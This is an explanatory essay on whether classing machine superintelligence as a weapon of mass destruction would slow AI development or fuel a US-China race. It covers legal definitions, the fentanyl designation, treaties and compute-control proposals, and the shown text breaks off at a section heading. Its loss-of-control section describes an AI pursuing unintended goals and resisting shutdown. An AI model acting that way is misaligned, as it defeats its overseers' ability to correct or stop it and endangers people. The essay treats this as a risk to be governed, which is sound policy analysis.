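# Treating machine superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction: would it slow development or start an arms race?

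## Superintelligence, weapons of mass destruction and the question at issue

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Some researchers, campaigners and politicians think it could do as much harm as a nuclear war. They want states to control it the way they control weapons of mass destruction (WMD), a category that covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons and, in the United Nations' wording, future weapons of comparable destructive effect. They use the comparison to argue that nobody should build superintelligence at all. Critics of the comparison, some of them just as worried about the technology, expect it to have the opposite effect, because a government that hears of a new superweapon will want one before its rivals have it.

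Both reactions already have a place in politics. In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, the first such call from a prominent American politician according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Britain also has a bill, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Sanders asked for progress towards a treaty against superintelligence and recalled that Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiated nuclear arms control. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had drawn a different lesson from nuclear history. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* quotes the commission's top recommendation in 2024, a "Manhattan Project-like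 program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people.

The dispute is more about cause and effect than about how dangerous superintelligence is. A person can believe it would be as deadly as the hydrogen bomb and still think it unwise to tell a president so. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. Their warning is about race talk in general. It applies to the WMD comparison only if calling superintelligence a weapon leads officials to conclude that they should get it first, which is the point in dispute.

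### Superintelligence, compute and the state of AI

Most definitions of superintelligence require AI to far exceed human abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Rendall and colleagues suggest that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, sets a much lower threshold. It would cover any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which is closer to what most writers call AGI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026)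 objected that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

The objection shows a real difficulty in defining superintelligence in law. A low threshold would cover products that people already use, while regulators might recognise that a system had crossed a high threshold only after the fact. The political scientist James Fearon goes further and asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. That is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the danger, but it doesn't help legislators write a definition.

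Partly for this reason, many proposals instead regulate compute, the processing power used to train or run an AI model, which is easier to count. Developers often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Much of the appeal of the nuclear comparison comes from these chips, because inspectors can look for them roughly as they look for enriched uranium. However, as algorithms and data improve, the same amount of compute yields a more capable model.

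As of December 2026, AI agents do much of the engineering for new AI systems, and a few researchers believe AGI has already arrived. In August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. Bilge (2026) recounts this in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for the campaign group ControlAI. The leading companies also believe they could be close to automating AI research, according to an open letter by 1,224 of their employees, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

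If automated research lets AI systems design better AI systems, each generation could shorten the wait for the next, and the step from AGI to superintelligence might take months or a few years. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion and disagree about whether it will happen. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated dates have since moved much earlier, and many now expect AGI within a decade.

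### Designation, controls and framing

People who talk of treating superintelligence as a WMD can mean three different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

One is a legal designation, an official act that places something in the legal category of WMD. Congress would do this if it added superintelligence to the definition of "weapon of mass destruction" in the federal criminal code.

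Another is weapons-style controls, which are rules copied from WMD treaties and export law, such as bans, licences, inspections and limits on key inputs. For example, the draft by Scher and colleagues would cap training compute and put large stocks of chips under inspection.

The last is weapons framing, or describing superintelligence as a WMD in public or official speech. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay published in the weeks after DeepSeek-R1 appeared, uses this framing in its title, compares AI with the atomic bomb and urges Washington to treat AI chips "more like uranium". It also calls for more American chip manufacturing and a sustained competitive edge over China, so it could lead a reader to support tighter controls, a faster American programme, or both.

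A state can adopt any one of these without the others. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and has loosened those restrictions several times, without classing AI as a weapon of mass destruction. The Sanders bill would imprison people who develop superintelligence for up to 20 years. Its sponsors liken this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but they don't call superintelligence a WMD in their summary. Framing can also occur without restrictions, as when the commission invoked the Manhattan Project to ask for money and speed but no new limits on anyone. Designation alone is the least familiar case. For example, a new line in a criminal code could punish anyone who used superintelligence to kill, while leaving companies and government laboratories free to build it. Legislators could pass it within a much larger bill without giving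 any speeches about it.

Those who want superintelligence handled like a nuclear weapon are mostly asking for controls, while those who worry about an arms race mostly fear that describing it as a weapon would start one. In principle, strict rules on chips and training could satisfy both sides if they were written in technical language that didn't attract military interest. But Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to adopt an agreement like theirs does not yet exist, and the obvious way to create it is to publicly compare superintelligence to the bomb.

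### Misuse and loss of control

One danger people have in mind when they compare superintelligence with nuclear weapons is that a state or group will use AI to do mass harm. The word "weapon" fits this danger because it suggests a user. Scher and colleagues list large-scale cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the possibilities, along with surveillance and propaganda that could concentrate power in very few hands. In all these cases the AI is a tool that does what its user wants.

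Loss of control is a different danger, in which an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop it. It could arise because a modern model's behaviour comes from an automated training process, not from code that developers write line by line. That process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights, and no one can edit them afterwards to set a particular goal. Training rewards a model for doing what its trainers want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training and different behaviour later. A capable system with the wrong goal would also have reason to resist being shut down, since that would thwart almost any goal it had. Such a system could harm people without hating them. Stephen Hawking, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compared it to an engineer who floods an anthill while building a hydroelectric dam.

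Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at all tasks would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence the same year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI that seeks power against human wishes poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

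Nuclear weapons offer only a weak parallel to loss of control. A warhead can go off by accident, but it has no aims and does not resist being dismantled. This difference affects what a government should want. If the worry is misuse, a cautious state has some reason to get the technology first and keep it from others. Which country builds the system matters much less if the worry is loss of control, because the builders would be among the victims.

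The WMD comparison tends to merge the two dangers, and misuse by a rival is the easier one for a security official to grasp. The TIME essay describes a scenario in which Beijing is on the verge of superintelligence, and argues that American security would be under existential threat whether or not Beijing could control the system. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the motive for a race is the belief that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They add that the same prospect makes racing dangerous, because it could start a war between the United States and its adversaries.

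A government that fully understood the risk of losing control of a superintelligence might still race to build one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the danger to argue for speed, on the grounds that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would behave as this argument assumes, with the leader choosing to use its lead for safety and its rival not trying to catch up in the meantime.

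### The treaties behind the comparison

Four institutions come up whenever people propose to control AI like a weapon.

- The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons, except for five recognised nuclear powers, which promise not to pass them on and to negotiate towards disarmament.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites and materials to detect any diversion to weapons.
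- The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons, but has no inspectorate.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, requires members to destroy their stocks, and has its own inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.

Nuclear law is an odd model for people who want nobody to build superintelligence. It lets five states keep their arsenals and concentrates on stopping everyone else, a policy known as non-proliferation. A minister who took this model literally might well conclude that their country should build superintelligence before the rules shut out newcomers. The biological and chemical weapons conventions are closer to what a ban on superintelligence would need, because they forbid the weapons to all their members.

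### What "slowing development" could mean

The claim that treating superintelligence as a WMD would slow development is also ambiguous. It can mean that fewer developers would be able to build the most advanced systems. Export controls on chips and rules against the spread of dangerous models limit this number, much as non-proliferation limits the number of states with nuclear weapons, but they can do so without delaying the leading developers.

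Slowing development can mean a lower pace at the frontier, so that the most capable models improve more slowly whoever makes them. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread the approach to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The extra time would let safety research and policy catch up, but companies would still be heading for superintelligence. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations made a looser call for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and asked for practical solutions. Slowing only one country is a weak way to slow the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest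 Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

Finally, slowing can mean a halt, in which development may continue up to some threshold but nobody may cross it. Scher and colleagues would set the threshold short of any AI that could automate AI research, and would keep it there until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. A halt succeeds if nobody crosses the threshold, however many developers are working below it and however fast they go.

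A single policy can reduce the number of developers while speeding up development. Suppose a government decides that superintelligence is a weapon, takes over its leading laboratories and merges them into one secret project with priority access to the country's chips. The number of developers falls, as it would under a good non-proliferation policy, but progress at the frontier may well speed up. If the project's purpose is to get superintelligence first, it also has no point at which it would stop.

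## What counts as a weapon of mass destruction, and what the label does in law

A legal designation would place superintelligence in a category that has no single definition. The United Nations has one definition and American law has at least four. These definitions differ on whether a weapon qualifies by its type or by the number of people it could kill.

### The 1948 definition

The UN's definition of a weapon of mass destruction dates from 1948, when its Commission for Conventional Armaments had to decide which weapons fell outside its remit. The commission excluded atomic explosives, weapons made of radioactive material, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also excluded any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or to the others on the list, a clause that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs quotes in *New weapons of mass destruction;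 radiological weapons* (1990).

In the Commission's debates, the American adviser Franklin Lindsay proposed a broader definition. TIME's *Armaments* quotes it as "any instrument or invention" that could destroy life and property on the scale of a plague, flood, famine or earthquake. Superintelligence would meet this definition if it is as dangerous as its critics fear, because the definition depends only on what an invention can do. The 1948 text uses the word "weapons" in its clause about the future, and most of the legal difficulty with AI comes from that word.

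The definition does not itself ban any weapon. From 1975 the General Assembly passed a long series of resolutions on new types of WMD, at first on the initiative of the Soviet Union, which wanted one treaty to ban them all in advance. Western governments replied that a ban on weapons nobody could describe would be impossible to verify, and they preferred a separate treaty for each new weapon once it had been identified. No general treaty resulted. In later resolutions, the Assembly asks the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum for arms control talks in Geneva, to watch for new types and recommend negotiations if one appears. A government could already raise superintelligence there. But Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, and governments would again object that nobody can describe a weapon that doesn't exist yet.

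### Four American definitions

Congress wrote its definitions of "weapon of mass destruction" over several decades, for different purposes, and never reconciled them. *When Is a Drug a Weapon?* (Del Terzo and Dunne, 2025) sorts four of them by whether they are based on a weapon's type or its effect.

The broadest definition by type is in the U.S. criminal code, which lists bombs, grenades and similar "destructive devices"; weapons "designed or intended to cause death or serious bodily injury" through poisonous chemicals; weapons involving a biological agent or toxin; and weapons designed to release dangerous radiation. It sets no minimum number of victims. Prosecutors have used this section against Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, and against people with pipe bombs. The law on the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led effort to intercept shipments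 of weapons of mass destruction, also defines them by type, but it lists only chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and their precursor materials.

The Defense Against Weapons of Mass Destruction Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs spying on foreign agents inside the United States, define WMD by effect. Both cover weapons that could kill or seriously injure a "significant number" of people, though Congress never specified the number. But both also limit the means of harm. As codified in the U.S. Code, the first law covers only harm from poisonous chemicals, a disease organism or radiation. FISA adds explosive and incendiary devices. Neither law would cover a machine that killed a million people by other means.

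None of the four includes a clause on future weapons like the UN's, so superintelligence is not a WMD in American law. Congress would have to amend a statute to make it one.

The label's effect would depend a good deal on the statute chosen. The criminal section punishes anyone who, "without lawful authority", uses a WMD or threatens, attempts or conspires to use one, with penalties up to death if someone dies, but it does not punish making or owning one. For some weapons, Congress has banned more than use. A section of the U.S. Code forbids people to build, possess, transfer or import radiological devices, and a similar section on superintelligence could stop a company long before anyone got hurt.

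### Does superintelligence fit?

The argument for counting superintelligence as a WMD has three premises. The first is that it could cause death on the scale of a nuclear war. The second is that the UN's definition allows for new weapons. The third is that a WMD need not be aimed, since germs and radioactive dust do harm wherever they drift after release. On this view, a system that escaped its makers' control and killed millions would belong in the same class as an escaped plague.

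The table applies the definitions to six cases. The entries below the handgun row are interpretations of the definitions' wording, because courts have had few chances to rule on such cases.

| Case | UN wording of 1948 | US criminal code | US laws that go by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe bomb | No, too small | Yes, as a destructive device | Only under FISA, and only if it could cause mass casualties |
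| Handgun | No | No | No |
| Armed drone swarm | If its effect rivals an atomic bomb's | Yes, if the drones carry explosives | Under FISA, if the explosives could cause mass casualties |
| Cyberweapon | Possibly, if its effect is comparable | Only if it kills by releasing poison or radiation | Only if it kills many people in that way |
| Model that helps design pathogens | Doubtful; the pathogen is the weapon | Doubtful, for the same reason | Doubtful, for the same reason |
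| Agent acting on its own goals | Comparable effect is possible, but "weapon" is doubtful | No | No |

The number of people a weapon kills has little bearing on whether it legally counts as a WMD. A pipe bomb can count as one in a US federal court even if it kills nobody. Handguns kill thousands of Americans a year but don't count anywhere, and deaths spread over many separate shootings don't make the handgun a mass-casualty weapon. So even if superintelligence could cause mass death, that would only partly satisfy the UN's wording and would not help it meet the criminal code's definition.

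Internationally, the category is open to new weapons such as drone swarms and cyberweapons, at least on paper. An American prosecutor, though, would treat a drone swarm as a weapon of mass destruction because of the explosives on board, and the fact that it was a swarm would be legally irrelevant. Malware is even harder to fit into American law. A program that blacked out a country in winter could kill a great many people without releasing any poison or radiation, and it would fall outside all four definitions. A program that opened the valves at a chlorine plant might meet one of them, because the deaths would come from a toxic chemical. This distinction seems odd, but Congress had particular weapons in mind when it wrote the lists.

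The comparison with a released germ is the most interesting premise, and I think most readers will find it more persuasive than it is.

A germ spreads without help once released, but the law calls it a weapon because of what someone did beforehand, such as growing it for an attack. If the same germ leaked from a vaccine laboratory, it would be a terrible accident. A model that helps people design pathogens fits the legal definition less well because it contains no biological agent. A prosecutor would charge the people who made the pathogen and treat the model as evidence. An AI agent that acts on its own goals fits least well. The statute punishes "a person" who uses a weapon, so there is no offence if nobody is using the agent.

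### Weapons that nobody meant to build

A person's intention can turn almost anything into a weapon. In 2005, Zacarias Moussaoui pleaded guilty to conspiring with al-Qaeda in the plot that led to the September 11 attacks. One of the counts against him was conspiracy to use airliners, which were built to carry passengers, as weapons of mass destruction. Similarly, someone who set out to kill a city's population with a superintelligence could make it a weapon in the ordinary sense, whatever its developer intended.

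Loss of control is harder to fit into the definition, because nobody intends the harm. One way around this is to rely on capability, since the Defense Against Weapons of Mass Destruction Act covers a "weapon or device" that has the capability to kill many people, even if nobody intends it to. A literal reading would include nuclear power stations and railway tankers full of chlorine, but no regulator reads the Act that way.

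The treaties deal with things that have peaceful uses in two ways. The chemical and biological conventions do it by banning purposes. A waterworks may use chlorine, though it is illegal to put it in a shell, and a laboratory may keep a germ culture if its type and quantity suit vaccine research. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Applied to AI, it would forbid building a system for mass killing but permit building the same system to cure cancer. It would therefore do little to prevent loss of control, because developers could lose control of a system they sincerely built to cure cancer.

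The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members without nuclear weapons from acquiring any nuclear explosive, even one for digging canals, because a peaceful nuclear explosive would also work as a bomb. States can therefore ban a whole category of technology, even one with civilian uses, if they can define the category clearly. Nuclear explosives can be defined by their physics. Superintelligence would have to be defined by tests of ability or by a proxy such as training compute, and both methods have difficulties.

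*Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) avoids much of this by borrowing the institutions of arms control without the definition. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to enforce a few global red lines. The main one is against "weaponization", which in the narrow sense means autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and in the broad sense means any AI system with a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable, even if it has no hostile purpose. Chesterman thought the narrow ban was attainable if it bound everyone equally, since states had already given up chemical and biological weapons on those terms. He was less sure of the broad one. He saw no immediate danger in 2021, and suggested that states agree on the principle of human control and periodically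 review progress towards general AI. That timetable suited 2021 better than it suits the present, when the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research.

### The fentanyl order

The United States recently tried to extend the label beyond the traditional list. On 15 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14367 and became the first president to classify a narcotic as a WMD, according to Jacobson (2025) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

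In 2019, the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering WMD had already argued in a memo that the label would let it use its own resources against fentanyl. Filter's *Trump Designates Fentanyl a Weapon of Mass Destruction* describes the whole campaign for the label as an attempt to get counter-WMD money. Also in 2019, the National Defense University's centre for the study of WMD saw no evident need for the label and no net benefit, in a report quoted by The Public's Radio. In 2022, 18 state attorneys general asked the Biden administration to adopt it. Rahul Gupta, who then ran the White House drug policy office, replied that it would give the government no new powers or resources, as The Marshall Project (2025) recounts.

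The order, which the Federal Register printed as *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), describes illicit fentanyl as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" on the grounds that two milligrams can kill. In it Trump gave five instructions:

- The attorney general was to pursue trafficking cases and heavier sentences.
- The secretaries of state and the treasury were to go after traffickers' assets and the banks that help them.
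- The secretary of war and the attorney general were to decide whether the military should lend resources to the Justice Department.
- The secretary of war was to add fentanyl to the armed forces' plans for chemical incidents at home.
- The secretary of homeland security was to use intelligence on WMD and proliferation to find smuggling networks.

All this had to be "consistent with applicable law", which is a severe limit because only Congress can change a statute. Del Terzo and Dunne cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court overturned President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote in that case that the president's duty to carry out the laws "refutes the idea that he is to be a lawmaker". Trump could tell agencies how to spend their time, but he could not add fentanyl to the criminal code's list of WMDs. A prosecutor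 who wanted to charge a dealer with using a WMD would still have to persuade a court that the list already covered the drug.

Del Terzo and Dunne see three obstacles. First, doctors have prescribed fentanyl as a painkiller since 1968, and even the illicit kind is made to be taken as a drug. Second, dealers may be reckless, but they want their customers to live. Third, buyers swallow pills willingly, whereas the statute's wording, "release, dissemination, or impact", suggests something like a sarin attack in a subway. The Cipher Brief's *What It Means Now that Fentanyl is Designated a "WMD"* quotes Trump as saying at the signing that America's adversaries traffic the drug partly "because they want to kill Americans". A prosecutor would have to prove that the particular defendant had that intent.

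There is some case for counting fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction. A kilogram holds about 500,000 lethal doses, which matters under laws that define a weapon by what it could do. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl derivative into a Moscow theatre to subdue hostage-takers, and more than 110 hostages died. But the Supreme Court has resisted reading weapons laws this broadly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014) it refused to apply the federal chemical weapons law to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and car, even though the law's wording seemed to cover them.

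If a court accepted that fentanyl trafficking is a WMD offence, the government's largest new power might be over property. Sanctions law lets the government freeze a trafficker's assets, while civil forfeiture for terrorism offences would let it keep them by showing only that its case was more likely true than not. WMD sanctions would add less, because a 2021 order already allows sanctions on foreign drug traffickers.

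Military help at home would be more contentious. A statute on "emergency situations involving weapons of mass destruction" makes an exception to the usual ban on soldiers doing police work. Mark Cancian, a defence analyst, pointed out to Jacobson that the statute still forbids soldiers to make arrests or take part in searches. Del Terzo and Dunne note that soldiers may do these things when necessary for the immediate protection of life, if civilian police can't. The statute doesn't define a WMD, although it refers to the criminal code's ban on using one.

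A president could also cite the designation to justify using force abroad. The first Trump administration cited chemical weapons when it struck Syria in 2018 without asking Congress, and a president might make the same argument for striking a cartel's laboratory. Anthony Clark Arend, a specialist in international law, told Jacobson that the order "has absolutely no meaning" under international law, since selling drugs is not an armed attack. The designation's use would be political, and experts recalled that George W. Bush had used WMD claims to argue for war in Iraq.

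Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'* (2025) objected that the order could open the way to militarised policing and abusive military action. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* raises more practical doubts. WMD plots are rare and fentanyl deals happen everywhere, so it is unclear how agencies could treat every deal like a dirty-bomb plot. Students who shared pills with friends might face longer sentences, which might make them afraid to call an ambulance. Foreign companies would not know which chemicals could get them accused of helping terrorists. If governments kept adding potent drugs to the category, controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons might weaken.

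Early official statements about the designation were emphatic. The head of the Drug Enforcement Administration, in DEA's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, called the drug "a mass-casualty threat, not a routine narcotics case", and *DEA Signals Broader Crackdown After Trump Calls Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'* (2025) reported that officials said they now had "more tools". No WMD prosecution of a fentanyl dealer has been widely reported since, nor has a court ruling on whether the drug counts as a WMD. In October 2026 a Washington man was facing a charge of drug selling, rather than a WMD charge, over pills that killed a 20-year-old, as Calabrese (2026) reported in *DC man charged with selling fatal dose of fentanyl*. The death was in May 2024, before the order, so the case is weak evidence either way. Several of the experts who spoke to Jacobson expected the order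 to do more to rally the public than to change the law, and no obvious development in court has contradicted them so far.

### An order naming superintelligence

Trump's order covers only "illicit" fentanyl, meaning fentanyl that someone makes, sells or holds in breach of the Controlled Substances Act, so hospitals can go on using the drug. No federal statute draws a similar line between lawful and unlawful superintelligence, though the Sanders and Casar bill would do so if Congress passed it. Until then, a similar order on superintelligence would have to cover all of it or set its own test, such as "developed without federal authorisation", which would not by itself bind a private company.

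An American laboratory could therefore keep training models after the order. Prosecutors would have no new crime to charge or to base a forfeiture on. If the president tried to seize the laboratory's chips on the strength of the order alone, the company's lawyers would cite *Youngstown*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills by executive order. Agencies could still put pressure on the company by adding conditions to their contracts or tightening the rules on security clearances, and nervous investors might pull out. But the same agencies could also decide that a company working on a potential superweapon deserved federal money and protection.

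A foreign laboratory would be more exposed. The president can declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and freeze foreign assets without showing that the threat meets any statutory definition of a WMD. FISA makes the international proliferation of WMD a ground for spying on foreigners in the United States, but Congress would first have to add AI to the act's own definition. The order would also give the president a ready argument for attacking a data centre abroad. It would not make such an attack any more permissible under international law, but the laboratory's home government might reasonably take the order as a warning.

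An order modelled on Trump's fentanyl order would have little effect on a government programme to build superintelligence. The fentanyl order directs agencies to act against other people's fentanyl, and a copy would direct them to act against other people's superintelligence. A president can command federal agencies directly, and so could forbid them to build superintelligence. That ban would take effect at once and last until that president or a successor withdrew it. But the fentanyl order contains no such ban, and a president could issue one without mentioning WMD.

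### Who the law binds

Much WMD law restrains everyone except the state that writes it. The federal ban on radiological devices exempts the government and its contractors. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges every state to stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but puts no new limit on states' own arsenals. Private companies are building most of the world's advanced AI, so a similar resolution on superintelligence would restrain them but not defence ministries.

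Nuclear law is the clearest case, since the non-proliferation treaty formalised what Chesterman describes as a two-tier system of haves and have-nots. A later treaty, in force since 2021, bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Under international law, states are generally free to do what they have not agreed to give up. Without a treaty on superintelligence, Chesterman argues, a government would only have to take reasonable care that AI on its territory didn't harm other countries, and warn them if it did. He doubts that a government would warn them quickly, and recalls that Moscow did not after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

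The chemical and biological conventions restrict their member governments' own weapons programmes. American law accordingly lets the government keep a chemical weapon only until it destroys the weapon, but lets it build and hold a radiological one. If Congress modelled a superintelligence law on the radiological rules, a company could keep building superintelligence by becoming a federal contractor. A law modelled on the chemical rules would not allow this, and would require the government to stop too.

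Even those bans allow defensive work. The biological convention permits research for protective purposes, and after smallpox was eradicated, the United States and Russia each kept stocks of the virus in what were officially reference laboratories. A laboratory can study a vaccine with a few sealed vials. It is hard to see an equivalent for superintelligence, since a government that built one to defend itself against others would have built what the ban was meant to prevent.

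## How weapons-style controls could slow development

Controls on chips and training runs need no legal designation, but AI would have to resemble nuclear technology in practice for them to work. The argument that they would slow development has four premises:

1. Frontier AI needs inputs that are scarce and easy to detect.
2. States can count those inputs and inspect how their owners use them.
3. The leading states would accept limits on themselves.
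4. Anyone working outside the controls would advance more slowly.

The first premise has the most evidence. Scher and colleagues point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors. The data centres that house the chips are hard to miss. The largest known site has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of measurement, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A site that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build.

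*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Controls on chips therefore work best before anyone has trained a dangerous model.

### Keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a non-proliferation policy aimed mainly at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Its three parts are compute security, information security and AI security.

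Compute security means knowing where the high-end chips are. Sellers would apply for a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, although firms with a good record could skip this if they reported every resale. Enforcement officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were at their recorded locations, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Officials would also supervise the disposal of broken or obsolete chips so that nobody could quietly resell them. New firmware, the low-level code that controls a chip's hardware, would estimate the chip's location from signal delays and disable the chip if it was in the wrong country. The estimate would be accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

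Information security protects research ideas and the weights of trained models. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to limit access to the weights and watch for insiders who might leak them. Their proposal is not meant to keep out a rival superpower's spies, which could take years and would force companies to part with many of their best people, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies.

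AI security covers models that the public can use. Developers would train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities, so that a virologist could get help that an anonymous account could not. Governments would test these safeguards. Developers would also be presumed partly liable if someone used their model to cause great harm, which would give them a reason to keep improving the safeguards.

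Models with downloadable weights are a serious problem for this policy. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model without showing identification. Hendrycks and colleagues respond by proposing an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. The ban could prevent future releases, but it couldn't recall a model already public. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The best reply is that even a temporary barrier helps if governments use the time to prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues call non-proliferation "not a permanent solution" and want policymakers to use the delay to stockpile protective equipment and strengthen critical infrastructure.

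The non-proliferation policy would slow development only by reducing how many groups can build or use the most dangerous systems. It doesn't limit how fast the leading developers can advance, so a government could carry it out in full and still reach superintelligence as soon as it would have otherwise. Under the policy, the United States and China would guard their chips, which is much easier to promise than limiting their own laboratories. The same strategy also recommends building more chip factories at home and relies on deterrence by sabotage to restrain rival superpowers.

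### An agreement that binds everyone

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would restrict governments and leading companies as well as terrorists. It defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft adds a presumption that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Officials would only have to show that a developer had broken a limit on compute.

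The limits on training work as follows:

- Anyone may carry out a training run below 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach that figure.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data in advance and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal unless the agreement's technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.
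- Models that predate the agreement may stay in use, but nobody may give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

Scher and colleagues set the ceiling for a training run at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. They chose a figure below the 2025 frontier because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it, and because better algorithms will allow the same amount of compute to produce a more capable model in future.

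Governments would first have to find the chips to enforce the ceiling. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work. Governments would update their register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

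Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power consumption or rerun a declared job to see whether the results matched. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still letting finished models run. If the inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to turn it off.

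The draft also restricts research into making training cheaper, spreading it across small sites, and improving AI chips. Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of these countries tried to build superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to sabotage and military force. Members could own and trade chips under supervision, which gives other countries a reason to join. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

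The draft agreement is meant to halt development. If some countries cheated or research continued in secret, it might still slow frontier development, but it would have failed at its main purpose.

### Secret sites and the two leading states

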